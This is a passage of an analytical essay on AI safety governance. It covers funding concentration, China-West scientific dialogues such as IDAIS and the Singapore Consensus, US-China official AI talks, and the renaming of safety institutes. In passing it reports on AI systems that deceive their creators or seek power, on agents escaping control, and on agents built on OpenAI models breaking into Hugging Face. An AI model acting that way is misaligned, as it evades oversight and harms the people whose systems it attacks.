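Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the field's funding. Manifund runs a platform on which donors support projects directly, so it appears in its own table. The percentages and the last two rows below are calculated from the bulletin's figures of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | 2026 forecast, $ million | Share |
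|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
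| Five smaller funders | 17 | 3% | 53 | 3% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |
| Herfindahl index | 0.54 | | 0.33 | |
| Equivalent number of equal funders | 1.8 | | 3.0 | |

On these figures, the field's effective number of funders rose in a year from fewer than two to three. If Coefficient had stopped giving in 2025, the other funders would have had to multiply their grants by 3.6 to fill the gap. In 2026 they would have to multiply them by 2.2, which is still more than most foundations could manage in a year.

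The 2026 column is an uncertain forecast. An estimate from a few months earlier had Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, moving $350 million, and the index using that estimate's figures was 0.38. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was completing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. If it gives only that $130 million, the index is 0.36. Coefficient's billion dollars is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics, but its public database omits some of its largest AI grants, including one of $160 million. Manifund warns that some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The table covers only philanthropy, not what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety research.

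Few people decide where the money goes. The bulletin's staff numbers add up to about 140 full-time posts, 75 of them at Coefficient. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million with a staff of about one. When the head of AI safety grants at Schmidt Sciences left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, Schmidt Sciences named no successor, and by November it had announced no awards from two competitions it had promised to decide that summer. On 3 October the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation it had announced three days earlier because it objected to the recipient's public statements. A grant-maker is entitled to do that, but the recipient has more trouble finding other funding in a field with three effective funders.

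Evidence on location is patchier, but Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, which together account for 67% of the funding forecast for 2026, both have their headquarters in San Francisco. All 15 jobs the OpenAI Foundation was advertising in November were there. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco in 2026 and is building a campus for more than 200 people. A fund set up by the company Mercor accepts only applicants based in the United States or Britain.

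Some funders are now based in Europe. Macroscopic is Swiss, Astralis operates from Britain and Sweden, and the investor Jan Beckers launched a €50 million fund in Berlin in September 2026. Together they make up 11% of the forecast. A funder's location is also only a rough guide to where its grantees work. Beckers's fund, for example, supports people anywhere. Still, American law governs the two largest funders, and the American government could restrict grants to foreigners without the recipients having a say.

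### Money from the companies under study

Several rows of the table include money from the same donors. Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient's money. He also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 and about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new system for pooling donations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Grouping the money by donor raises the index only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.35.

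The source of the donors' wealth matters more, because all of them depend partly on the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs its AI resilience team. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, though the promise is not legally binding, and many of their employees also plan to donate. If investors lost faith in AI companies, all these donors would become poorer at the same time. FTX's grantees faced a similar risk because their funding depended on the price of one company's assets.

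The other danger is to the research. A scientist who shows that a company's model is unsafe, or who argues for a law that would slow its release, may lower the value of the shares that fund her salary. She can see this without being threatened. Foreign governments may see it too. A Chinese official, for example, has an easy reason to dismiss a warning about AI if the researchers who wrote it are paid from the wealth of an American AI company.

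Some funders have tried to separate themselves from such interests. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which expects the donations to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. This removes much of the conflict of interest in new investments, but it does not cover shares that donors hold personally.

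Astralis has a stricter rule and refuses money from major AI companies, their employees, governments and political parties active in AI policy. It pools gifts from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. Of the funders in the table, it has the clearest interest in international cooperation, particularly with Asia, including China. Its rule has not stopped it from growing, and it expects to move about a twentieth of the total in 2026. But money raised this way could not support most of the field.

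### One large funder or several

Philanthropists disagree about whether the coming donations from AI fortunes should go to Coefficient or to new foundations. People who favour several large funders argue that when one programme officer's judgement decides whether an organisation survives, its managers start to consider what the funder will think before what the problem requires. An error or scandal at the dominant foundation also affects everyone it supports. They also think a single foundation is unlikely to be good at both $100,000 grants to beginners and $100 million grants to established institutes. On this view, the number of foundations matters less than whether another one could become a grantee's main supporter if the first withdrew.

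Defenders of concentration answer that experienced grant-makers are rare, so new foundations would either hire them away from the old one or do without them and choose worse projects. Another objection to adding funders is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg named in 2016. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. A harmful project needs only one backer, and it is more likely to find one when there are more funders.

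Suppose, for illustration, that each funder decides alone, mistakenly approves 5% of harmful projects and rejects 30% of good ones, and that the funders' mistakes are independent. At least one of five funders will then pay for a given harmful project with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and all five will reject a given good one with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2%.

| | One funder | Five acting alone | Five voting by majority |
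|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful project gets money | 5% | 23% | 0.1% |
| A good project gets none | 30% | 0.2% | 16% |

Whether one funder or five is better depends partly on whether funding a bad project does more damage than missing a good one. In most research, five independent funders are better, because a bad grant wastes money but a missed one loses a discovery. But if a project could spread a dangerous technique or wreck a negotiation between governments, a 23% chance of a bad grant is alarming.

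The last column is close to the remedy that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed, in which people in this position share what they know and defer to the group's judgement. Five funders who compare notes make fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single funder, which has no equal to talk it out of a bad idea. Real funders gain less than the table suggests, because they often hire from the same circle and read the same arguments, and so tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, the unilateralist's curse is a better argument for consultation among several large foundations than for having only one.

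### Authors who connect separate fields

Publications offer a way to measure dependence on people. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased decisions. They did not sort authors by country, so their study is not evidence about cooperation between Chinese and American scientists.

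Researchers collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 keywords, and used a language model to discard false matches, which left 6,442 papers. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, keeping the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of the links they counted, 83.1% joined two safety authors or two ethics authors, and 16.9% crossed between the fields. When they removed the 400 authors with the most links, about 9% of the network, the share of links that crossed between the fields fell from 16.9% to 9.3%.

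The divide is probably less sharp than those figures suggest. Just over half the authors in the network had a mixed record, with keywords from both fields in their papers. The study also found that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were within their own field. These figures fit with the overall 83.1% only if the overall figure leaves out links to people with mixed records, who are the most likely to connect the two fields.

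Most of the concentration of links between safety and ethics researchers in a few authors comes from the usual structure of scientific collaboration. A few people write with many others, as in the scale-free networks that Albert, Jeong and Barabási studied. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they kept the same network but assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%. The same test would work for countries if someone sorted the authors by where they work.

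### A senator's letter about GovAI

Once the field began to influence policy, American politicians took an interest in its foreign connections. On 21 November 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to find out whether GovAI had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The committee's press release about the request, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), accused European governments of trying to hold back American AI.

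The act requires people who engage in political activities in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz wrote that GovAI had commented on proposed federal policies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and sent staff to lobby in Washington, and that it was about to hold a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. He described its American branch as a shell with a "virtual office", and noted that its director lived in Britain and most of its board members were foreign. The act exempts scholarly work, but Cruz argued that the exemption covers only groups that do nothing else.

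Cruz's legal argument had a gap because he called GovAI a "principal", while the duty to register falls on agents. He could have argued that the American branch or visiting staff were agents of the British organisation, since the act's definition of a foreign principal includes private bodies. But his wider complaint was that European governments were steering American policy, and his only evidence was GovAI's collaboration with the British institute. He did not identify any government that funded or directed GovAI. One of GovAI's main supporters had been Open Philanthropy, which is American.

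GovAI replied that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024). The threat soon lessened. Garland left office in January 2025, and in February his successor, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments.

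Even an unsuccessful complaint of this kind can harm a small research group. The group has to pay lawyers, and officials who might have invited its staff to meetings have a reason to invite others. In 1961 a Senate subcommittee made a similar charge against Pugwash, which by then had supporters in the White House. GovAI's British base had freed it from Oxford's hiring rules, but Cruz used that base against it. A foreign group can avoid the act by staying out of American policy, but that is hard while the largest AI companies and most of the field's donors are in San Francisco.

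## Private dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists, 2019 to 2026

The senator who complained about GovAI in 2024 objected to European influence. Contact with Chinese scientists is politically riskier, but Chinese and Western AI experts have held private talks since 2019. A few people who know both China and the West well have done much of the work on these talks.

### How a private dialogue works

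These dialogues are track-two talks, as Pugwash was. An organiser both sides trust invites the participants individually, and they talk in private for two or three days. In some series they also draft a joint statement, which participants sign in their own names. No government approves the wording, so a single country cannot block it as it could in the IPCC. The participants then take the result to governments, through their own contacts or at a meeting the organisers arrange.

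The Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), on 10 and 11 March 2024, followed this pattern closely. FAR.AI, a research charity in Berkeley, California, describes the meeting in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The scientists spent the first day discussing research and regulation and agreed on a statement, which they presented to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day. By this account the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is weak evidence that they meant to act, because officials are usually polite to famous guests.

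These meetings are often only loosely "private", and closer to track 1.5 dialogues, in which officials take part alongside non-officials, than to pure track two. Two signatories of a later IDAIS statement work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry. A senior official of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed another IDAIS statement.

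### Brookings and Tsinghua

The oldest series deals with AI in national security. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing began it in October 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings, led the American side, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side. In essays published together in December 2020, the two discussed placing some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons and keeping people responsible for how such weapons are used. The participants also worked on a shared glossary, because American and Chinese officers can mean different things by the same translated word. The talks did not depend on Allen, their American founder, and continued after he left Brookings in June 2022.

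American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them in California the previous November. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office.

The public record connects the private talks only loosely to the official meeting in Geneva. A month before that meeting, Ryan Hass of Brookings and Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon until 2023, published advice on how to conduct it. The private talks had also dealt with human control of weapons for years before Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the American government had adopted that position for its own nuclear forces in 2022, so if the talks influenced anyone on this point, it was probably the Chinese government. That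 would be hard to establish without Chinese records.

### Five meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. Russell's research centre, CHAI, announced the result in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, which quotes him as saying that if developers cannot show that their systems are safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

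International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists signatories for the first four meetings. The last three columns below are counts from those lists.

| Meeting | Main demand | Signatories | Based in China | Had signed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | 19 | 4 | – |
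| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that AI developers must not cross | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a "global public good", with emergency agreements between states | 31 | 11 | 16 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify, and safeguards against deceptive AI | 32 | 15 | 21 |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | – | – | – |

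The Beijing statement, the most restrictive, called for a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A government that enforced it would have to stop some of its own companies' work, and would want proof that its rival was doing the same. The Venice statement therefore called for research into how to verify developers' and states' safety claims, and the Shanghai statement proposed an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

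The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a Chinese-language report by Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR. All four founders attended. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that they signed a statement warning that within a year, groups with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. The signatories called on states to recognise this as a common threat and prevent it together. This request is politically easier than the Beijing red lines, because the attacker is a third party whom both governments already want to stop. Companies would also have to act, since the statement's priorities include stronger safeguards on the most advanced models.

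### Who organises and who pays

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk developed the first meeting with FAR.AI, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, another FAR.AI page, the Forum began as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, which handled its money and legal obligations, and became independent in the second half of 2024. So an American charity was legally responsible for the dialogues when they began, although the first meetings took place in England and China.

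Each later meeting also had local or institutional partners. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, helped host the Venice meeting. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, were partners in Shanghai, and an AI governance group at Oxford was the partner in London. Partners provide rooms and introductions that a small organiser could not easily get. The Shanghai meeting ended on 25 July 2025, the day before the World AI Conference opened there. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the conference, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes it as a hub for policy dialogues and side events. Foreign scientists could attend both on one trip, and senior Chinese officials were already in the city.

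The Forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs, but its public description of the dialogues does not name the donors. Without knowing who gave and how much, outsiders cannot calculate a Herfindahl index of funding concentration or judge how easily the series could replace its largest funder. A ban on company money also still allows donations from people and organizations that own stock in AI companies, as several of the field's largest donors do.

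The comparison with Pugwash appeals to the organisers' partners. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, presents IDAIS as a similar exchange. It credits Pugwash with influencing treaties including the partial test ban, though Pugwash's best-documented proposal for that treaty failed.

### The same people return

The first four lists contain 106 signatures from 58 people. Twenty-eight people signed at least twice, and six signed all four statements: Yao, Bengio, Russell, Heide, FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. The 14 people who signed three or four statements supplied 45% of the signatures. FAR.AI's own list also includes Zhang as a signatory in Venice, which would make him the seventh to sign all four, and McGurk at the first two meetings.

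Previous signatories made up 46% of those who signed in Beijing, 52% in Venice and 66% in Shanghai. The rise is partly automatic, because each meeting adds to the pool of previous signatories. Some repetition is also useful, because people who have already argued over one text can make faster progress on the next, and a Chinese scientist is more likely to be frank with someone she has met three times.

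Relying on the same people is riskier on the Chinese side. Six of the people based in China signed at least three statements, and four of those six work at Tsinghua: Yao, Zhang, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a professor of public policy. Fu also leads the Chinese side of the Brookings talks. Tsinghua is a state university, so a single instruction from the state could remove most of the experienced Chinese members from IDAIS and end the Brookings talks in their present form. There is no sign that Beijing wants this, and the university publicises its part in the dialogues.

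Replacing these people would take a long time. Yao, who was 79 at the London meeting, taught at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Zhang spent years at Microsoft. Both know how American institutions work and have old colleagues there. A younger Chinese researcher who has never lived in the United States may be just as good a scientist but would have to build trust with Americans from the beginning.

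Nobody on the four lists of signatories gave an affiliation with OpenAI or Google, two of the companies whose systems most concern the signatories. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and the head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed in Beijing. A joint text can still influence a company with no signatory, but the drafters are less likely to learn what that company would accept.

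### Singapore and the research agenda

Singapore's government brought in more of the companies by asking participants only to agree on which problems in AI safety most need research. On 26 April 2025 it convened more than 100 participants from 11 countries, when many researchers were already in the city for ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. A committee of scientists drafted the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the participants commented, and the editors revised it to reflect points on which they broadly agreed. It divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

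This method finds common ground well but does not rank problems precisely, so a government would still have to decide which priorities to fund first. The participants did not bid for places on the list or divide a fixed budget, so they could support one priority without giving up another.

Singapore repeated the exercise in May 2026, and the new edition appeared in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power grids and other systems to withstand failures and attacks that developers do not prevent. A companion report set out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. One principle, least privilege, is that an agent should get only the access it needs for its task.

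The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. State institutes from Britain, Japan and South Korea also took part, but no contributor was listed as working for the American government. Eight of the 14 steering committee members, including all four founders of IDAIS, had signed at least one IDAIS statement. The Singapore exchange therefore reaches many more organisations than IDAIS but depends partly on the same people.

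Singapore was a convenient host because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and Chinese citizens have not needed a visa for short visits since February 2024. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and helped to plan the exchange, argued in 2025 that Singapore did not expect to build the most powerful systems and would have to live with those that others built. It therefore had an interest in getting both sides to talk. Hosting also raises a small state's standing. However, the arrangement makes the exchange dependent on one government. Singapore's regulator provided much of the secretariat, although the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, shared the work.

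Research priorities are easier to agree on than limits because neither side has to stop doing anything. A Chinese laboratory can study how to detect deception in a model while an American one trains a larger model, and both can use the findings. If one side does less research than it promised, the other loses little. Under a ban on certain systems, a side that complies falls behind if its rival cheats, so neither will agree without a way to verify compliance.

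For open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, the 2026 edition recommends researching safeguards that survive modification and testing what a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it to cause harm. Researchers everywhere can endorse that work, but a limit on releasing the models would be much more contentious, since Xi has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed a shared open-source community for developing nations, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

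The Singapore document acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that they need stronger incentives to use them. More research will not create those incentives. Scientists from rival countries have found it easiest to agree on work they would mostly like to do anyway, while companies and governments still have to make the harder decisions.

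### What an open letter can do instead

An open letter can gather signatures without this kind of organisation. People who sign one, such as *Pacing the Frontier* of July 2026, endorse a text that others have written and take on no further duties, and no secretariat is needed after publication. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction worked the same way in May 2023, when Zhang and another Chinese scientist, Zeng Yi, signed it alongside Bengio. Both Chinese scientists attended the meeting at Ditchley Park five months later.

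A letter is hard for a government to disrupt because it needs no visas or conference rooms, and it stays published if a donor later withdraws. But the signatories cannot question each other through it or discover that an objection rests on a mistranslation. Officials also learn little from a signature that took five minutes, unless the signatory risks trouble at work by giving it. Attending a dialogue takes several days, a long flight and sometimes an employer's permission. The other side therefore learns more from a scientist's attendance, but these requirements also make a dialogue easier to stop.

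### Permission to travel

In early March 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. In 2018 Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, at the request of the United States. Those who did travel had to report their plans to the authorities beforehand and report afterwards on what they had done and whom they had met.

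The dialogues continued despite the advice. IDAIS met in Shanghai that July, and Yao and Zhang travelled to London the following April. None of the five meetings has been in the United States, so the organisers had less to rearrange than if they had planned to meet in California. But meeting elsewhere gives Chinese scientists fewer chances to speak to American officials, who are mostly in Washington. The published accounts of the Beijing and Shanghai meetings mention senior Chinese officials, while the account of the Venice meeting mentions policymakers without giving their countries.

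Location also affects who signs. People based in China made up half the signatories at the two meetings in China and 30% at those in England and Venice. Distance and cost explain some of this, but a host can also invite local company heads who would not travel abroad for two days of talks.

American rules also create obstacles. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain ties to institutions that support the Chinese military's use of civilian technology. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". President Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, which left applicants unsure what the policy was. A famous professor may still get a visa under such rules, but they affect students and junior researchers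 more, and these are the people who could one day replace Yao and Zhang as scientists with friends in both countries.

Since 2021, US federal policy has required scientists who receive government grants to disclose foreign positions and support, and a 2022 law excludes members of some foreign talent programmes from federal research awards. The disclosure requirement is modest, but between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department also prosecuted several academics over Chinese connections. It dropped some of the cases, including one against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT. Scientists who remember these prosecutions may decline invitations to Beijing even when the rules allow them to accept.

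Companies also risk trade restrictions. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu AI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. Two of Zhipu's leaders had signed IDAIS statements in 2024, but nobody from the company signed the Shanghai statement. The listing does not forbid conversation, and Zhipu's people may have stayed away for other reasons.

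### Leaks, propaganda and intelligence

Critics can reasonably object that these talks pose a security risk. An American expert who explains how to test a model for cyberattack skills may also teach a rival which skills to develop, a problem that Bucknall and colleagues raised about joint testing. The talks may also serve Chinese propaganda, because Beijing can point to Western scientists in Shanghai as evidence that it behaves responsibly, while Chinese participants can hardly criticise their government's record in public. When China's foreign ministry welcomed official talks in September 2026, its spokesman called them an "important pathway" and in the same answer argued for giving the United Nations a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

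The risk of leaks lies mainly in informal conversations, such as those over dinner, which outsiders cannot check. A statement about red lines contains no technical secrets, and the Singapore agenda is public. The meetings were also unlikely to be purely propaganda, because the Beijing and Shanghai statements would have constrained Chinese developers as well as American ones, though China could still gain prestige from a sincere meeting.

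Some former American officials defend talks with China on security grounds. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is heading and where it is failing. She said that refusing to talk would keep the United States from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was discussing talks between governments, but her argument also applies to private ones, since scientists can often judge a laboratory's progress better than diplomats can.

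Her argument is also likely to alarm the Chinese security officials who decide who may travel. If American officials value the talks as a source of intelligence, a Chinese scientist who attends them needs to be able to justify it at home, and the debriefing reported in 2025 looks like an ordinary precaution. If each government uses a dialogue to watch the other, both have a reason to keep it open and it may well last, but the participants will probably be less candid.

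### The official channel of 2026

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of formal talks on AI safety, after a gap of two years. By July the two governments had announced few details. The subject had become more urgent after April, when Anthropic released its Mythos model, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks worried officials in both countries.

Economic ministries handled the preparation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the trade negotiating teams had also discussed AI. Four days later, after Xi's visit to the White House, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*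 (2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would advance at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The leaders met for an hour on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons. In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi calls in general terms for AI to stay under human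 control, with no mention of the military.

Accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not describe a separate session of the AI dialogue. Unless officials met without announcing it, the exchange due by November either consisted of the leaders' own conversation or did not take place. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the day of the summit that the governments also still had to settle the details of the incident channel. The two governments could evidently arrange a meeting quickly when they wanted one, since the Board of Trade that the same leaders had set up held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

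The main evidence that private talks prepared the official dialogue is that they covered similar subjects. Bessent's list of topics in September included AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, all of which the London statement had covered in April. Participants in the Brookings talks had begun discussing the military use of AI seven years before the Shenzhen agreement. Chinese officials had also heard the scientists' proposals in person in 2024 and 2025.

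But governments could learn of the same dangers in other ways. Mythos appeared in the same month as the London meeting, and in July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The people known to have prepared the September agreement were trade negotiators and a treasury secretary, and reports of their work do not credit the scientists. On this evidence, a political decision created the official dialogue, and much of its agenda came from real incidents. The private talks may have made a smaller contribution, invisible from the outside, by giving officials familiar proposals to draw on.

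Experts could matter more in making the incident channel work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably employ technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that seriously harm people or the economy, such as an AI system mistakenly attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. The scientists at IDAIS discussed early-warning thresholds in Venice in 2024 and could help draft these rules if either government asked.

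## Summits, safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

Governments have also employed experts of their own. According to China Daily, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The summit led to two lasting projects, a network of state institutes that test AI models and the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain has done the most to keep both going. But the institutes can test the strongest models only if American companies let them, and in 2026 the American government began to decide when the companies could allow this.

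### Ten institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The American one followed in February 2024, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. That April, the two countries agreed to develop tests together. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute access to new models before and after release but had no legal force (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Anthropic had already worked with the British institute to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

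At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The institutes launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which became the first chair. China had signed the Bletchley declaration but was not a member.

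The network is a forum for offices that their own governments pay for. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed four tasks:

1. research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results;
2. common practices for testing, which might include joint tests;
3. shared approaches to interpreting the results;
4. the inclusion of countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

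Each task came with the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had promised to share any particular result.

### How "safety" disappeared from the names

The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but the Paris meeting in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit. The Paris declaration called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, sustainable and safe, as Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reports. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

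According to CronicaWeb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'*, people briefed on the American decision objected that the text did not clearly separate democratic from authoritarian uses of AI, and pointed out that China had signed it. The British government said that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" (Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*). Refusing to sign had few consequences for the two governments, and signing would not have bound them to much. The earlier summits had also produced broad agreement on risks but no binding rules (*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*).

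Three days after the summit closed, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also cited the first *International AI Safety Report* on the possibility that models could become dangerous even if nobody misuses them.

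CronicaWeb treats the new name as an attempt to please Trump, and the timing supports that. But in his letter, Kyle kept the most serious risks within the institute's remit and added a team on criminal misuse. He also instructed the institute to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

The American change went further. In March 2025, NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI continued to evaluate models for threats to national security, but the department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That instruction gives CAISI a reason to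 be wary of any foreign partner whose test results might support a new law.

NIST renamed the institute's consortium of outside organisations in May 2026, again dropping the word "safety". MeriTalk's *NIST AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* lists its six working groups, including one on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had published no records of the old consortium's meetings or results, so outsiders cannot tell how much work the change affected.

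At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, and all ten members stayed.

### A new label or a different job

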